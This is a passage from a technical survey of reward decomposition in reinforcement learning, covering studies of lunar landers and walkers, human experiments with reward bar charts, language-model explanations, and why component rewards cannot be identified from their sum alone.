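Juozapaitis and colleagues used the RDX and MSX to inspect landers that had learned to land well, and were surprised to find shaping rewards behind almost every decision. In a typical example, the craft is close to the pad and the agent compares firing the main engine with doing nothing. The MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance from the pad, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there.

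MacGlashan and colleagues found similar results with a different algorithm, continuous controls and the influence metric. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large share of the influence throughout training, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents may have relied too heavily on shaping. The crash penalty's share was large at first but shrank as the agents learned not to crash. The landing bonus had little influence early in training, and several components never had much.

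The dominance of shaping is more telling than it may look. Under exact potential-based shaping, each step's shaping reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is the score of a state. In the discounted sum over an episode, every score after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... = −Φ(s_0)

If the score counts as zero once the episode ends, the shaping component's value depends on the current state and not on the action, so every shaping bar in an RDX and the influence of shaping would be zero. The lander's shaping departs from this form, as noted earlier, so its terms do not cancel completely. Large shaping bars must come from those departures or from errors in the value heads. If the heads are accurate, the shaping is changing what the agent prefers, which shaping is not supposed to do.

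The crash penalty may still be important. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent follows its policy again from the next step, and a competent policy can make up for one missed frame of braking. The crash values of two actions may therefore be almost equal, even though the agent learned to brake because of the crash penalty. Training a lander without that penalty would settle whether it matters, but neither study reports doing so.

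Component values also exposed errors that the total would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA's heads predicted huge positive values for components they regarded as pure penalties, such as velocity. They traced this to Adam, the widely used optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Adam's adaptive step sizes could push a prediction slightly above zero early in training. The learner then used that prediction in its next targets, and the error grew. (Velocity is an odd example, because in the standard simulator that term is a change in score and turns positive when the craft slows down. The size of the predictions is better evidence of a fault than their sign.)

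MacGlashan and colleagues repaired the two faulty heads mentioned earlier. For the crash head, whose predictions drifted above zero, they capped the training target at zero and penalised positive outputs. This kept the predictions negative, but the agent landed no better. For the landing head, whose predictions stayed flat after touchdown, they added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical error fell from 5.61 points to 1.05, and the correlation with the actual return rose from 0.52 to 0.996. These cases illustrate their warning that value estimates "represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". An RDX drawn from the faulty landing head would have correctly shown the agent's prediction, even though that prediction was wrong.

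### The falling penalty in the walker

Early on, while the agents controlling the harder walker mostly stood still, the falling penalty had more influence than the reward for forward progress. The order reversed as the agents improved. The forward head also predicted values near zero, meaning that the agents predicted little reward from moving forward. Both signs suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested this diagnosis by raising the penalty's weight during training.

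The weight started at 0.01, so the actor mostly ignored the penalty at first. The falling head could still learn the penalty in full, because the heads predict unweighted components. Over the first 200,000 training steps of ten runs, the agents made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant weight, and forward progress had the larger influence from early on. This is better evidence than anything from the lander, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as they had predicted. The paper is inconsistent about how fast the weight rises. The printed formula brings it to 0.96 after about 5,000 steps, while the text describes it as close to 1 after a million.

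Influence can also explain single moments of a walk. In one run by a trained agent, forward progress outweighed the falling penalty except at two points. At one, the walker was about to fall into a pit, and forward progress outweighed the penalty again once the walker had steadied itself. At the other, the walker met an obstacle it could not pass, and the falling penalty continued to outweigh forward progress while it stood there. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot move forward prefers standing to falling, and that more exploration might get it past the obstacle.

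### Do the explanations help people?

Engineers who build agents can check a bar chart of component values against the code. Experiments with people are needed to tell whether the charts help anyone else, and the best evidence comes from video games and a driving simulation.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes two online experiments, one with a simulated highway and one with Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recruited 164 people for each and, after screening, kept 127 for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants judged several agents trained with different priorities. For each pair of components, such as driving fast and changing lanes, they decided which one the agent gave more priority, or whether it gave both equal priority.

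The researchers compared four groups of participants, varying whether they saw bar charts of the agent's component values and how the moments they saw were chosen. The moments were either sampled at random from the agent's play or selected by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments where the choice of action matters most. Groups with bar charts saw still images instead of short videos, because the bars change from moment to moment.

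The bars helped in both experiments. On the highway, each group with bars did better than each group without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same four comparisons all had p-values below 0.001. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without bars (p = 0.002). The p-values do not measure the size of the benefit, but Septon and colleagues give success rates for two agents whose priorities were hard to tell apart.

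| What participants saw | Fast driver: correct | Ghost-hunting Pac-Man: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments, stills with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments, stills with bars | 55% | 31% |

The designers gave the fast driver 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For this agent, bars raised the success rate by 26 to 29 percentage points, though the 95% confidence intervals are wide (41% to 69% for the best group). For the ghost hunter, bars made little difference once participants saw important moments. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. Compared with guessing, no group did well on the ghost hunter, and people who watched only videos of the fast driver did worse.

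Ms. Pac-Man also shows why component values can be more informative than the reward formula. The agent trained with equal weights mostly went after pellets, because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who read only the formula would expect the agent to hunt ghosts, since a ghost is worth between 20 and 160 points and a normal pellet is worth 1.

These results warrant caution. The questions were about priorities among components and the bars showed component values, so participants could answer many questions by picking the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They trained the agents with HRA, so the bars showed how each agent scored its options but not the rewards it would later collect.

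Participants who saw the bars answered more questions correctly than those who watched videos of important moments, but they did not feel more confident or more satisfied. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they understood the agent.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 participants, 97 of them gamers, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in a laboratory. One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen the agent focuses on. A third saw reward bars for every available action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. The researchers asked participants to predict the agent's next action at each decision point, and afterwards scored their descriptions of how the agent worked.

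According to the study's abstract, only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Reward bars alone may still have had an effect too small to detect with about 31 people per group. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ask how agents should explain themselves to people without training in AI. The two studies suggest that reward bars help such people identify an agent's priorities, but the evidence that bars alone help them understand its behaviour is weak.

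### When the rewards arrive

A component value does not show when its rewards arrive. A crash value of −60 could mean a certain crash in fifty steps, discounted from −100, or a 60% chance of a crash right now. A person watching the lander would want to know which. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split values by time step to answer such questions. Their method predicts the expected outcome O_h at each step h after an action, and the discounted sum of these outcomes gives back the ordinary value:

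Q(s,a) = O_0 + γO_1 + γ²O_2 + ...

The method obtains O_h by learning the values of the first h steps and the first h+1 steps, subtracting the first value from the second, and removing the discount. The outcome can be a component reward or an event. For an event, O_h is the probability that it happens at step h.

Ruggeri and colleagues charted the likely timing of events for a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and a failed move still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the charts showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they showed a probable stop for fuel first and a pickup only from step 18. The policy had learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units, which a single fuel value for each state would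 not make obvious.

The taxi environment is small enough to compute the true probabilities. The mean squared errors were at most about 0.0006, but the largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. An explanation that compares a chosen action with a rejected one can therefore be badly wrong in rare cases. Ruggeri and colleagues did not test the charts on people.

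### Explanations in words

Language models can turn component values into sentences. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm picks up objects by shape and colour, and the reward has one component for each property. Each action is a grasp at a chosen point, because a movement such as "left" could lead to any of several objects and would be hard to explain. A language model receives the component values and differences as text and answers questions about them.

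The printed example shows how a sign error can make such an explanation wrong. The chosen cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, while a rival cube scores 0.577 and 0.426. The differences are −0.02 and +0.09, but the text given to the language model lists −0.02 and −0.09, which implies that the chosen cube scored lower on both. A program could catch the error by checking that the listed differences add up to the difference between the totals, which is +0.07 here.

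*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split the reward into components. The system has five language-model agents that answer an operator's questions about a trained controller. One of them reads the code of the reward function, rewrites it to return separate parts and names each part. The researchers tested it on a simulated plant in which two pumps must hold the water in two tanks at set levels. The reward penalises the squared error in each tank and abrupt changes to the pumps, so it has three natural parts. The system runs a simulation forward from the current state and plots the rewards that follow, rather than learning a value for each part.

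With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right explanation tool. That figure doesn't measure whether it split the reward correctly or named the parts well. Another agent checks generated code, but its instructions cover only alternative control policies, not the reward split. Checking that the parts add up to the original reward would be simple, but it wouldn't catch wrong names.

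The system's answers can also repeat the mistake that the RDX was meant to prevent. When asked what the controller was trying to achieve at one moment, the system answered that the controller was prioritising the second tank because that tank's penalty was the largest. But the penalty may be large only because the tank would be far from its target under any pump settings. To show that the controller favours the second tank, the system would have to compare the chosen pump settings with others, component by component.

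## Can the components be recovered when only their sum is known?

TalkToAgent could split the plant's reward into parts because one of its language models read the code. Many learners, including those using the standard lunar lander, receive only the total at each step and would have to infer the parts from it. A learner cannot determine the parts from these totals, however many it collects.

Suppose the component rewards R_1, ..., R_n have weights of 1, and the functions g_1, ..., g_n of the state add up to zero in every state. Replacing each R_i with R_i + g_i is a reallocation, because it moves reward between components without changing their sum.

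1. The new components add up to Σ_i R_i + Σ_i g_i = R, so the learner receives the same reward at every step.
2. Each component value Q_i^π changes by the expected discounted sum of g_i. The g_i cancel at every step, so these changes cancel too, and the total Q^π stays the same for every policy π.
3. The policies with the highest total value are therefore the same as before.

With other weights, one adds g_i/w_i to R_i and the argument goes through unchanged.

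On a finite set S of states, the functions g_i consist of n|S| numbers, and the zero-sum condition imposes one equation per state. That leaves (n−1)|S| numbers that can be chosen freely, or (n−1)|S||A| if the components also depend on which of |A| actions the agent takes. One can give n−1 of the components any values, as long as the last one makes up the difference. For the lander's nine components, a sample of 1,000 states leaves 8,000 numbers free.

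Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out that two useless decompositions always exist. One gives every component an equal share, R/n, and the other gives one component the whole reward and the rest zero. For example, nine heads labelled "landing", "crash" and so on could all predict R/9, and their sum would fit the data perfectly.

Knowing the signs of the components helps only a little. If every component is a penalty, a total of 0 means that each component is 0, but a total of −3 can still be split in infinitely many ways.

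### How a reallocation changes the explanation

Suppose a lander just above the ground can brake or coast, and either action ends the episode, so each component's value equals its reward. The table shows two sets of components with the same totals.

| Action | Crash, set A | Fuel, set A | Crash, set B | Fuel, set B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Coast | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
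| Brake minus coast | +3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Under set A, the agent brakes because avoiding a crash is worth more than the fuel. Under set B, it brakes to save fuel, although braking makes the crash penalty worse. Braking has the same advantage of 2 points under both sets. Someone who knows that engines burn fuel would reject set B at once, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and in a less familiar task people might not notice that a set is wrong.

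Here the reallocation only swaps the two labels. Other reallocations would give differences of +1 and +1, or +100 and −98. When the learner has just the totals, only the sum of the bars in a reward difference explanation is evidence about the task.

More accurate value heads would not help. drQ converges to the correct component values for whichever components it is given, so it would learn set B as accurately as set A. The Cliffworld experiments could measure the heads' errors only because the designers had supplied the components.

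### Restricting what each head receives

Designers often know which objects matter to which component, and they can build that knowledge into the network. Take a 5 × 5 grid with an agent, a monster and a treasure. Each can be in any of 25 cells, so there are 25³ = 15,625 states. If two heads both receive the full state, there are 15,625 free dimensions. Now suppose the total has the form

R_1(agent, monster) + R_2(agent, treasure)

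and each head receives only the two positions it needs. A reallocation adds some g(agent, monster) to R_1 and some h(agent, treasure) to R_2, with g + h = 0 in every state. Hold the agent and the monster still and move the treasure. The value of g cannot change, because the treasure is not one of its inputs, so h cannot change either. Moving only the monster shows in the same way that g does not depend on the monster. What remains is g = f(agent) and h = −f(agent), which is one free number for each of the agent's 25 cells.

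| Inputs of the two heads | What can move between them | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Full state for both | Any function of the state | 15,625 |
| Agent and monster; agent and treasure | A function of the agent's cell | 25 |
| Monster only; treasure only | A constant | 1 |

This restriction makes some facts about the components identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them. If the monster moves next to the agent while the agent stays put, f(agent) cancels from the change in R_1, so the data determine how many more points the agent loses when the monster is nearby than when it is distant.

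Explanations of the agent's own moves are much less protected, because f(agent) changes whenever the agent moves. Suppose that stepping left instead of right gains 3 points on the monster component and loses 1 on the treasure component, and that the episode ends after either step. If f is 4 points lower in the left cell than in the right one, the differences become −1 and +3, the same reversal as before. Cutting the free dimensions from 15,625 to 25 is therefore not enough to make this explanation trustworthy.

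Even adding a constant to a component can change which action has the higher value for that component. If the task never ends, adding c per step raises the component's value by c/(1−γ) for every action, so the constant cancels when actions are compared. It doesn't cancel if the actions lead to episodes of different lengths. Suppose going left ends the episode in 5 steps and going right ends it in 9, with no discount. Moving 1 point per step from treasure to monster then adds 5 points to the monster value of going left and 9 to that of going right. The monster difference (left minus right) falls from +3 to −1, and the treasure difference rises from −1 to +3.

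The totals can expose some errors in the designer's assumption about the inputs. Suppose the agent stays in one cell, and the total is 0 with both objects far away, −10 with only the monster near, and +5 with only the treasure near. If the total is a sum of these two heads, it must be −10 + 5 = −5 with both near. A total of −2 would rule out every choice of R_1 and R_2. A total of −5 would support the additive form but still leave f(agent) undetermined.

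### Missing and correlated combinations

The proof above moved the treasure while everything else stayed fixed, so the data must contain states that differ only in the treasure's position. If the monster always stands on the treasure's cell, every function of the agent's and treasure's positions is also a function of the agent's and monster's positions. The data then contain 25 × 25 = 625 different states, and any amount of reward can move between the heads in each. This leaves 625 free dimensions, as many as if both heads received the full state.

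For intermediate cases, a graph shows how many free numbers there are. For a fixed agent cell, it has one dot for each monster position and one for each treasure position, and a line joins two dots if that combination occurs in the data. (This assumes that each position occurs at least once.) The amount moved between the heads has to be the same at both ends of every line, so each connected cluster of dots has one free number. The 50 dots form a single cluster if all 625 combinations occur, and 25 clusters if the monster always guards the treasure.

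The learner therefore doesn't need every combination. For each agent cell, 49 well-chosen combinations can connect all 50 dots, and the remaining 576 totals then follow from the additive form, as the −5 did above. Those totals will be wrong if the objects interact in a combination that the data lack. Control data tend to have such gaps because a competent agent avoids dangerous situations. A good lander is rarely both fast and close to the ground, so its flights provide little evidence of how the speed and height terms combine there.

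So far the designer knew which inputs belonged to which head. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved a stronger result for images, where the learner must also discover the inputs. Their network turns an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image as a sum of parts, each computed from its own block of those numbers. They assume that the true images are also such sums and that the network rebuilds every training image exactly. Each learned part then equals one true part plus a constant image, and these constants sum to zero. The order of the objects and the coordinates that encode their positions may still differ from the true ones.

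The theorem has several conditions:

- The object positions in the training data must form a connected set, so that one can pass gradually from any arrangement to any other without leaving it.
- Two different positions of an object must never produce the same image part.
- The parts must be smooth and "sufficiently nonlinear", which requires each observation to contain at least q numbers.

The threshold is q = d + Σ_B |B|(|B|+1)/2, where d is the total number of position coordinates and |B| is the number in block B. Two balls that move only up and down give q = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If they also move sideways, q = 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The colour images in the experiments contain 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, far above the threshold. The theorem never applies to a single total reward, because that reward is one number and q is 2 even for one object with one coordinate.

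In one experiment, the training images contained two balls but never showed both in the upper half. A score of 100 meant that the learned numbers matched the balls' true heights perfectly. The additive network averaged 91.5 over ten runs, against 70.6 for an ordinary network. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive network scored 89.5 and the ordinary network 73.7. Both networks reconstructed the training images accurately, so it was impossible to tell from that accuracy which one had separated the balls. The additive network scored lower when the training positions formed a disconnected set.

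Statisticians meet the same problem in generalised additive models, which predict a quantity from a sum of functions, usually with one feature per function. They call dependence between the transformed features "concurvity". Under the exact definition in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023), concurvity is present if some functions g_i of the features, not all zero, satisfy c_0 + Σ_i g_i(X_i) = 0 on the data for some constant c_0. Adding such a combination to a fitted model reallocates the sum among its components without changing the predictions, but only in ways that the inputs to each function and the data allow.

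Components can be unidentifiable even when their input features are uncorrelated. Siems and colleagues drew Z from a normal distribution, set X_1 = Z and X_2 = |Z|, and trained a network with one head per feature to predict X_2. The two features have zero correlation, but the head that receives X_1 can compute its absolute value and so produce the same output as the other head. In the trained network, the two heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.92. A lander with one head for signed tilt and another for the size of the tilt would have the same ambiguity. Uncorrelated sensor readings are therefore not enough to show that a robot's components are identifiable.

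### When the total is uncertain too

All of this assumed that the learner knows the total reward at every step. Often it gets only the return of a whole flight, someone's preference between two flights, or demonstrations by an expert. These data only partly determine the total reward, which makes the components more ambiguous too.

Suppose a four-step flight earns 100 points for landing or loses 100 for crashing, both on the last step, with no discounting. A second reward function adds 20 points on each of the first three steps and subtracts 60 on the last. A landing still returns 60 + 40 = 100 and a crash 60 − 160 = −100, so the two reward functions can't be told apart from the total returns of whole flights. This change is potential-based shaping, with a score Φ that is 0 at the start and end of the flight. A head labelled "landing" could therefore output reward during the descent or only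 at touchdown and fit the returns equally well.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined about the reward given different kinds of data. They assume finitely many states and actions, a known discount and environment, unlimited data, and behaviour or judgements that follow the assumed model. In the table, an impossible transition is one the environment never makes, and an unreachable transition is one that never occurs on any path from a starting state. With "noisy" preferences, the probability of preferring the option with the higher return is a logistic function of the difference in return.

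| What the learner observes | Changes to the total reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states; any change on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy preferences between trajectory pieces of any length | Any change on impossible transitions |
| Noisy preferences between complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states; any change on unreachable transitions |
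| Noiseless preferences between pieces of any length | Positive rescaling and any change on impossible transitions; in some environments, also any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless preferences between complete trajectories | At least shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, positive rescaling, and any change on unreachable transitions |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly the changes in the row above |
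| The full policy of an agent that favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones | Any shaping; moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its average, including any change on impossible transitions |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the set of optimal actions the same in every state |

Noisy preferences contain more information than noiseless ones because they indicate how much better one flight is, as well as which is better. If people prefer flight A to flight B 60% of the time, the learner can infer that the difference in return is small.

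This means that the g_i in a reallocation no longer have to add up to zero. They can add up to any change that is undetectable from the data.

The effect is easy to count for demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, like SAC, and so takes every action with some positive probability. They suppose that an observer knows its exact policy π, the discount, the size λ of the bonus, and the probability T(s'|s,a) of each next state. For any function v of the state that the observer cares to choose, exactly one reward produces the policy π together with v as the agent's value function:

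r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

Since v is arbitrary, |S| dimensions of the reward remain free. With one agent in 25 cells and 4 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy provides 75 independent constraints, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so 25 dimensions remain free. Splitting that reward into two components adds another 100 free dimensions, so 125 of the 200 dimensions are free.

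Observing the agent in a second setting can close the gap in the total. Suppose two such agents have the same reward but different discounts or different environments. Cao and colleagues call the pair of settings value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s')

can hold for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. (The tilde marks the second setting.) In that case, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, place the matrices I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of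 this matrix is 2|S| − 1.

Some rewards cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. For example, a "wind damage" penalty that depends only on the wind adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never affects an expert's choice.

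Rolland and colleagues also consider experts whose reward is a weighted sum of d known, linearly independent components. Only the d weights are unknown, and a similar rank test, with the components as extra columns, shows whether two experts' policies determine the reward. If no weighted sum of the components is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly. If some weighted sum is constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. Demonstrations can therefore show how much weight an expert gives to fuel use if the fuel component is already defined. When the components are unknown, (n−1)|S||A| dimensions remain free even if the total reward is known exactly.

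Preferences between short clips raise problems of their own. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set a lower bar for success. They call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all clips of a fixed length lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The usual model, in which people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards, can fail in three ways:

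- Noiseless answers can hide the sizes of rewards. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a win or −10 with equal chance. With a win of 11 the risky action is better on average, and with a win of 9 the safe one is. People who always prefer the larger reward rank the three outcomes identically in both cases.
- A constant added to every step cancels when the clips are equally long. If episodes can end early, that constant matters. Changing −1 per step to +1 per step turns an agent that hurries to its goal into one that avoids it.
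- Clips of a single step contain no information about the discount, which can change the best policy.

In the table, noisy preferences between pieces determine the reward on all possible transitions. This is consistent with the lost constant because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between pieces of different lengths, including an empty one, and these comparisons determine the constant.

Knox and colleagues prove that a different preference model is identifiable. It assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to optimal. As they define it, identifiability guarantees the right optimal policies but not the right reward, so it does not make the components identifiable. The guarantee also holds only if people judge clips by regret. In a grid-based delivery task, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the usual model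 did.

### Uniqueness by convention and uniqueness by evidence

A modeller can always get a single answer by adding a rule for choosing among decompositions, but whether the labels are justified depends on why that answer is unique. If two tasks have the same total reward, but one is built from set A in the lander example and the other from set B, a rule that uses only the totals gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. That answer is unique by convention, whereas an answer is unique by evidence if the data, together with assumptions that are true of the task, rule out the alternatives.

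The functional ANOVA, named after the statistical analysis of variance, is a widely used convention for splitting a function into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows why such a split needs a rule. Its argument can be applied to a lander that loses 1 point when it is both fast and low. One model puts the whole penalty in a joint term for speed and height. Another subtracts 1 for being fast and 1 for being low, and its joint term adds 1 back if at least one is true. The two models always produce the same reward, but the speed term for a fast lander is 0 in the first and −1 in the second.

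The functional ANOVA requires every term to average zero over each of its inputs. Lengerich and colleagues reach that form by moving averages out of the joint term, which they call purification. Starting from the model with only a joint term, and giving all four situations equal weight:

1. When the lander is fast, the joint term is 0 at high altitude and −1 at low altitude, an average of −0.5. Move −0.5 to the speed term for "fast", which leaves +0.5 and −0.5. When the lander is slow, the average is already 0.
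2. At high altitude, the joint term is now 0 for slow and +0.5 for fast, an average of +0.25. At low altitude, the average is −0.25. Move both averages to the height term.
3. The speed term is now 0 for slow and −0.5 for fast. Move its average, −0.25, to the constant.

| Situation | Constant | Speed | Height | Joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and high | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
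| Fast and high | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Slow and low | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Fast and low | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The other model purifies to the same table, so the method can be used to check whether two training runs learned the same function. But the result depends on how often each situation occurs. With equal weights, the speed term differs by 0.5 points between fast and slow. If the lander spends only 10% of its time at low altitude, whatever its speed, the difference shrinks to 0.1. How often an agent visits each state changes as it learns, so the "speed" component could shrink during training even if the reward stays the same.

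Lengerich and colleagues saw a similar dependence outside control, in models that imitate COMPAS, a risk score that courts use in bail decisions. The choice of distribution considerably changed the strength of the terms. (The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed any of their signs.)

Utility theory, which represents a person's preferences as numbers, has a convention based on a reference outcome. If the preferences satisfy additive independence, a condition that allows utility to be written as a sum over attributes, an interviewer can ask about one attribute at a time. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses gambles to do this. For example, the person chooses between a certain, middling fuel level and a gamble that gives the best level with probability p and the worst otherwise. The p at which the person is indifferent places the middling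 level on a scale from worst to best.

Those answers don't show how fuel compares with a soft landing. To put the attributes on a common scale, the interviewer asks about complete outcomes that differ from a reference outcome in a single attribute. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the reference as "an arbitrary outcome", though people usually pick the worst one, and its utility is set to 0 by convention. The person's answers are evidence about the shape and relative importance of each term, but not about the zero point.

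The "GAI" in the title stands for generalised additive independence, which allows the terms to share attributes, as the monster and treasure heads share the agent's position. A reference outcome then does more than set a zero. Pick a reference position m⁰ for the monster and t⁰ for the treasure, and define

R_1(agent, m) = R(agent, m, t⁰)

R_2(agent, t) = R(agent, m⁰, t) − R(agent, m⁰, t⁰)

If the total has the additive form, these two terms add up to it exactly. But suppose the agent loses 2 points in some cells because the ground is rough. The formula assigns that penalty to the monster component. Defining R_2 before R_1 would assign it to the treasure component instead, and no data could justify preferring either order. The functional ANOVA would give the agent's position its own term, which would at least keep the penalty for rough ground out of the monster component.

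Siems and colleagues use another rule to deal with concurvity: they penalize correlation between the outputs of the model's heads, averaged over all pairs. One of their experiments shows which part of the result comes from the data and which from the rule. The target was equal to X_1, and they trained 40 networks in each condition. When X_2 was an exact copy of X_1, the penalty made each network rely on one of the two features, with no preference for the true one. When the correlation was 0.9, the networks relied on X_1 more often, because the data contained cases where the features differed. In control, the true components can themselves be correlated. Fuel and crash components often are, because braking burns fuel and prevents crashes, so the penalty would push the heads away from them.

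A reference outcome can provide evidence if the label implies the component's value there. A "monster" component should be zero when there is no monster. If the designer can remove the monster from the simulation and record the totals, those totals are the treasure component, and subtracting them from the ordinary totals gives the monster component. This removes all 25 free dimensions, including the constant. The method assumes that everything left without the monster belongs under "treasure", so the penalty for rough ground would count as part of the treasure component unless the designer gave it its own component.

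## How do algorithms choose one decomposition among many?

Removing the monster from the simulation works because it gives the learner new data. An algorithm that receives only the summed reward, in an environment it cannot redesign, must choose among infinitely many decompositions that fit equally well. Researchers have dealt with this by adding a preference to the training objective, such as one for components that depend on few things. The algorithm can find the true components if they satisfy that preference better than any alternative does. Otherwise it returns wrong components that still add up to the right totals.

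An invented task shows the effect of each preference. A delivery drone flies over a grid with two pads, A and B, whose positions change from episode to episode. Landing on either pad earns 3 points for delivering a parcel and 2 points for recharging the battery, and ends the episode. The designer intends two components, delivery and charging. But the learner receives only the total of 5 points at either pad, so it could equally use one component for the reward at pad A and the other for the reward at pad B.

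### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh look for components that an agent can collect one at a time. Their network computes a number F_i(s) for each of n components, and a softmax function turns these numbers into shares of the environment's reward:

R_i(s) = R(s) · exp(F_i(s)) / Σ_j exp(F_j(s))

The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the components always add up to the total. This also means that each component has the same sign as the total, and that if the total is 0, every component is 0. In the invented landing described earlier, the first step had a fuel penalty of −0.3 and a shaping reward of +4, for a total of 3.7. The softmax would give every head a positive number at that step, so no head could learn to output the fuel penalty.

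To choose the shares, let π_j be the policy that is best for component j alone, and let U_i(π_j) be the expected discounted sum of component i under that policy. The method maximises

J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)

averaged over starting states. The first sum is what each policy collects of its own component, and the second is what it collects of the others. The table gives the scores for the drone, without discounting. The last column uses a weighted version of J, explained below.

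| Split between two heads | Own reward | Others' reward | J | Weighted J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery 3 and charging 2, at both pads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 16.2 |
| 2.5 each, at both pads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| All 5 points to one head | 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | about −5 to 0 |
| 5 at pad A and 5 at pad B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

(In the third row, one policy has nothing to collect, so the score depends on whether it happens to land.)

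The split by pad scores much better. The method assumes that each component can be collected separately, but a drone that lands to deliver a parcel also recharges. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition never divides the reward of a single state between components, as the designer's components do at both pads.

The policies depend on the components and the components on the policies, so the method trains both together:

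1. A separate DQN for each component learns a policy from stored steps, using that component's current reward.
2. From each of a sample of stored states, the method runs every policy for up to 10 steps and adds up every component's reward along the way.
3. It adjusts the softmax network to raise the score.

The second step needs several runs from the same state, so the environment must allow a reset to any chosen state. A simulator can usually do this, but nobody can put a real drone back in mid-air with the same speed and battery charge.

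Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. Reaching a corner moved the agent to a random square. With two heads, the method split the grid into halves. With three, it assigned the top half to one head and one bottom corner to each of the others. With four, it gave each corner its own head, but not in every run. In one run it assigned all four corners to one head, and in another it assigned three corners to one head and the fourth to a second, leaving two heads empty.

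A head gets stuck this way if its reward shrinks to zero before its policy has learned to collect anything. The policy then has nothing to learn from, and the head never recovers. Grimm and Singh made this much rarer by multiplying each U_i(π_i) in the first sum by a weight:

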